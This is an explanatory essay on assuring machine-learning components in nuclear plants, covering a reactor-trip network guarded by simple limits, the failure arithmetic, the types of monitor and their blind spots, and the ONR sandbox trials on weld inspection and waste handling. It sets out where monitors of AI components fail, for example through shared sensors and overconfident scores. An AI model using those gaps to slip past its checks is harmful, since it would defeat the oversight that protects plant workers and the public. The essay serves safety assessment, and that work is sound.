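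### Faults that no simple limit covers

The pressure trip acts only when the pressure is high, so it gives no protection against a leak, which lowers the pressure. Engineers could add another simple limit, such as a shutdown below 130 bar, if the reactor can safely keep running until the pressure falls that far. But some faults might do damage while each reading, taken alone, is still normal. The network is most valuable for these faults, and the safety claim for them still depends on it.

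A few such faults can dominate the result. Suppose simple limits cover 90 per cent of demands and fail on 1 in 10,000 of them, while the network alone covers the rest and misses 1 in 100. The overall pfd is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the faults that only the network covers. To bring the network's contribution down to 1 in 10,000, the simple limits would have to cover 99 per cent of demands.

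This difficulty is common because if a conventional system could work out the right answer for every input, the plant would use that system instead of a network. Monitoring is practical when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Adelard gives the example of an AI system that proposes designs. It can fail most of the time and still be useful if conventional analysis can pick out the good ones.

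When nobody can check the answer directly, engineers can look for signs that it is unreliable. Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they watch. The reactor examples in this table are illustrative.

| Type of monitor | What it watches | Example for the reactor network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the operating domain | Raises an alarm if reactor power falls below 20 per cent or more than two sensors fail | Each reading can be in range while the combination is unlike anything in the training data |
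| Health | The network's internal signs of uncertainty | Raises an alarm if the score is close to 0.5 | The network can be wrong with a score of 0.01 |
| Behaviour | Whether the output stays within fixed limits | Shuts the reactor down above 160 bar, whatever the score | Somebody must be able to state the limit |

In this table, only the behaviour monitor could support a strong claim. Programs that detect unfamiliar combinations of inputs usually also depend on the training data, so they share the network's problems. Adelard advises engineers not to rely heavily on these programs at present, and warns against treating a network's "confidence value" as a probability.

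### Shared sensors, false alarms and extra demands

A monitor can share the network's faults even if its software is perfect. Suppose a technician miscalibrates the pressure sensors that both computers use, so that they all read 5 bar too low. At a true pressure of 163 bar, the trip receives a reading of 158 and does not act, and the network may also classify the reactor as normal. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors are in this state when a fault occurs, and the delay is enough to cause damage, this possibility alone gives a failure probability ten times the claimed 1 in 10,000. The trip therefore needs its own sensors, preferably of a different type and calibrated separately.

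The two components can also rest on the same false assumption. If engineers had left the rate limit in the trip, and the network had learned from its examples to ignore sudden jumps, both would fail on every fast pressure rise.

False alarms are a separate problem, because the trip can start a shutdown but cannot cancel one. Suppose the network wrongly signals for a shutdown once a month. Engineers could make the system act on the network's signal only when the pressure is also above 150 bar. If the pressure is that high 1 per cent of the time, and false signals are unrelated to pressure, false shutdowns fall from 12 a year to about one in eight years. But a leak lowers the pressure, so the system would also ignore the network's warnings of leaks.

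A reactor has a fairly safe state to go to, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response for the Cruise car in San Francisco, but the car dragged a pedestrian while doing so.

The arithmetic changes if the network controls the plant instead of protecting it. Suppose a network replaces the computer that adjusts the pumps and heaters, and its mistakes push the pressure past the limit twice a year. The trip is as good as before, but the frequency of unprotected faults is now

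2 demands per year × 0.0001 = 0.0002 per year,

or one in 5,000 years instead of one in 100,000. The network may also cause pressure changes that no ordinary fault would produce, so the trip's 46,050 tests would no longer represent the demands it faces. A dutyholder using a network for control must therefore limit how often it makes mistakes, even with an excellent monitor.

### Minimising trust in the network

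In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for this kind of design. They hold that engineers should understand almost completely how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and argue that it should shift the other way.

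This argument is persuasive for the reactor. An engineer can describe what the pressure trip does in one line of algebra, but nobody can do that for the network's 9,409 numbers. The strongest objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby raise themselves, concerns systems that have to interpret their surroundings. A guard that stops a driverless car from hitting other vehicles needs their positions, and often only another machine learning component can supply them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using diverse components and dividing the operating domain into small parts. But two networks trained on similar pictures may miss the same pedestrian, just as programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same demands.

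A critic could also say that engineers have never fully understood conventional protection software. Informed outsiders still had doubts after the assessment of Sizewell B's 100,000 lines of code. This weakens the contrast between conventional software and machine learning, but it strengthens the case for a small monitor, because a trip that only compares pressure with a limit needs far less code.

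It is less clear how a dutyholder would show that its staff understand anything. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that safety cases are becoming an exercise in producing documents, and that automation could make this worse by producing documents that look consistent but that nobody understands. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he treats understanding as the ability to use an account to explain, reason and act. People often think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

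He proposes two new documents. An Understanding Basis would justify why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each participant would state what they personally understand, so that others could challenge it. An engineer responsible for the reactor might have to explain what happens if the network misses a fast pressure rise, which sensors the trip uses, and what discovery would change their mind.

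People can also explain a mistake fluently. The team that wrote the rate limit had a coherent account, in which the requirement, the code and the tests were all based on the assumption that sudden jumps came from broken sensors. Bloomfield allows for this by insisting that an account also be checked against real examples that have the property in question. A recording of one real fast pressure rise would have exposed the mistake.

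His proposal is still work in progress, and a statement of understanding could easily become another form that people sign without much thought. The idea would probably work better as an interview, where an assessor can ask questions the engineer has not prepared for. A monitor makes the interview easier to pass, because the engineer has to explain only why the plant is safe when the network is wrong.

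### What nuclear regulators have examined

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper published by the UK, US and Canadian regulators in September 2024, classifies uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. Its principles cover existing engineering practice, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life and a documented assurance case. The regulators emphasise the system around the AI component, which makes sense because they doubt that anyone can quantify the component's failure probability.

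ONR has since tried this approach on real proposals in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and dutyholders work through a realistic application before anyone seeks approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project, completed in March 2026, with Rolls-Royce Submarines, the company building Hinkley Point C, Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services. In designing the process, ONR also drew on the work of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which organised its first such exercise on AI, called a RegLab, with contributions from ONR and the Environment Agency.

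The sandbox covered two areas. Every proposal used networks that developers train with labelled examples and then freeze. In the first area, one AI component searches radiographs of welds for defects and another classifies each defect as acceptable or unacceptable. A qualified radiographer reviews the films with unacceptable defects but only a sample of those the AI has cleared.

The target is the existing industry standard, a 90 per cent chance of detecting an unacceptable defect, shown at 95 per cent confidence. The developers could demonstrate this with 29 representative defects, by the formula for failure-free tests, if the AI found them all. Good manufacturing produces few defects, so even 29 may be difficult to collect, and developers may have to use artificial ones or examples from elsewhere. The developers also trained and tested the models without any images of sound welds, so it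 is unclear how often the AI would raise a false alarm on one.

The radiographer's sample is a weak check on the AI. Suppose 10 welds in 1,000 have unacceptable defects, the AI misses one, and the radiographer checks 1 in 20 of the cleared films. The radiographer has a 5 per cent chance of finding the missed defect. If the AI deteriorated and missed five, the chance of finding any of them would still be less than 1 in 4. Regularly mixing in films with known defects would reveal the deterioration much sooner. However, ONR describes the AI as one of several independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm.

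The second area was nuclear waste. In one proposal, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge, and the AI estimates how runny the sludge is from how they deform. It then advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. Using three drops protects against an odd-shaped one, but not against dirt on the lens, which would affect all three images.

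In the other waste proposal, the AI picks out particular items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector then checks how radioactive they are. The detector is a good monitor because it directly measures the property that matters. But the AI currently detects only about 80 per cent of the items, while the existing manual process has sent none to the wrong place. If the AI is used to remove intermediate-level waste from low-level waste and the detector checks only what the AI picks out, 200 of every 1,000 intermediate-level items could stay in the wrong stream. To catch these, the detector would also have to check the waste that the AI leaves behind.

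For the discussions, participants drafted mock assurance cases built on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at first, and it will continue to meet them. ONR expects evidence about the data, testing and tools, in proportion to the AI's role. Dutyholders need enough expertise to judge what a contractor sells them, and a plan for deciding which changes require revalidation. They should apply stricter controls at first and relax only those that experience shows are unnecessary.

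ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it based this finding on limited information and says it is not a formal regulatory position. A separate team would assess any real application. The proposals also provide little evidence about a reactor trip, because an operator or a detector can take time to check waste.

### Keeping or replacing the two-part procedure

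The sandbox's three claims do not mention production excellence or independent confidence-building, the two parts of ESS.27. They cover what the system must do and whether it does it, which is closer to the broad purpose of a safety case. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests considering new interpretations of the two parts, changes to the Safety Assessment Principles, more detailed claims, and "property-based approaches to assurance to replace PE/ICBMs".

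These are research recommendations, and ONR has not adopted the replacement. The draft principle meant to succeed ESS.27 keeps both parts. ONR would therefore expect both kinds of evidence for a network that has to meet a demanding claim, although it has not explained what would count as enough of either.

Replacing the procedure with a list of required properties has some appeal. A property such as "the network signals a shutdown whenever the pressure exceeds 160 bar" means the same for a network as for a program, and a team can test it or try to prove it. Development techniques written for human programmers apply much less to a network. But a list of properties specifies only what someone must show, whereas ESS.27 also specifies who must check it. If the supplier chose the properties and supplied all the evidence, a false belief about pressure jumps could persist just as it does now. Any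 new scheme should keep a separate requirement for outsiders to question the properties.

Adelard also proposes introducing AI in stages. Early uses, such as predicting maintenance or helping operators sort alarms, would have little effect on safety. The next uses would be ones that conventional limits can control, such as an AI trip with a conventional system or an operator as backup. Adelard notes that false trips would still cause outages, so the AI would need some assurance of its own. Uses that are hard to monitor would follow if the consequences of failure are tolerable, and safety-critical uses would need the strongest justification.

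This order is sensible, but success at one stage provides only limited evidence for the next, as with altitude advice for pilots. Adelard also considers how easily others can notice a failure, and rates an undetectable failure of a safety-critical function as the highest risk. A plausible score of 0.01 from the reactor network during a real fault would be such a failure.

Adelard's support for protective architectures should not count as independent confirmation of Bloomfield and Rushby's case, because Bloomfield was the first author of Adelard's 2021 report for ONR and the 2026 reports build on it.

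### AI in nuclear plants, and the dispute over assurance

No power reactor is publicly known to rely on machine learning for its protection. In April 2026, ONR reported only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Adelard thinks the industry is still early in the first of three phases. It expects regulators to accept the first AI components in the second phase, for low-integrity functions.

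The uses that do exist mostly provide information. In November 2024, for example, the operator of the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI tool to help staff search the plant's documents. Such a tool cannot control the reactor, but a wrong answer could still mislead someone making a maintenance decision.

Supporters of faster adoption can point to large estimated savings. ONR cites estimates of about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new plant and £100 million to £500 million for sludge handling at Sellafield. It also cites an estimate from the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, that automated waste sorting could save more than £400 million. In March 2026 the government accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's recommendation of a programme to increase the use of digital technologies,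 including AI. Supporters can also argue that faster adoption could improve safety, because people who sort waste by hand may receive a radiation dose and slow decommissioning leaves old hazards in place for longer. A dutyholder ignores those risks if it compares a new system only with perfection.

In November 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published *Fission for Algorithms*. In it, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who have both worked at Adelard, argue that the rush to power AI data centres is being used to justify weaker nuclear regulation. They also object to plans for language models to draft licensing documents, because the value of licensing lies in the analysis and challenge behind the documents. Their concern about speed has some basis in policy, since the executive order that cut back the ACRS also required the NRC to decide on new reactor applications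 within 18 months.

The argument for adopting AI is strongest for jobs like waste sorting, where a detector can check the AI's output and mistakes are recoverable. That argument doesn't justify removing the detector check, and the savings from using AI would be a poor reason to accept a weaker safety case for a reactor trip system.

Guerra and Khlaaf's warning applies most strongly when AI writes the safety documents, because no simple limit can distinguish a sound hazard analysis from one that is merely plausible. Suppose a language model drafts the safety case for the original pressure trip from the supplier's records. It would probably explain, clearly and consistently, that the program discards sudden jumps because they indicate a broken sensor. Only a reviewer who knew how the pressure behaves in a real fault would object, and engineers who stop writing such analyses may lose that knowledge.
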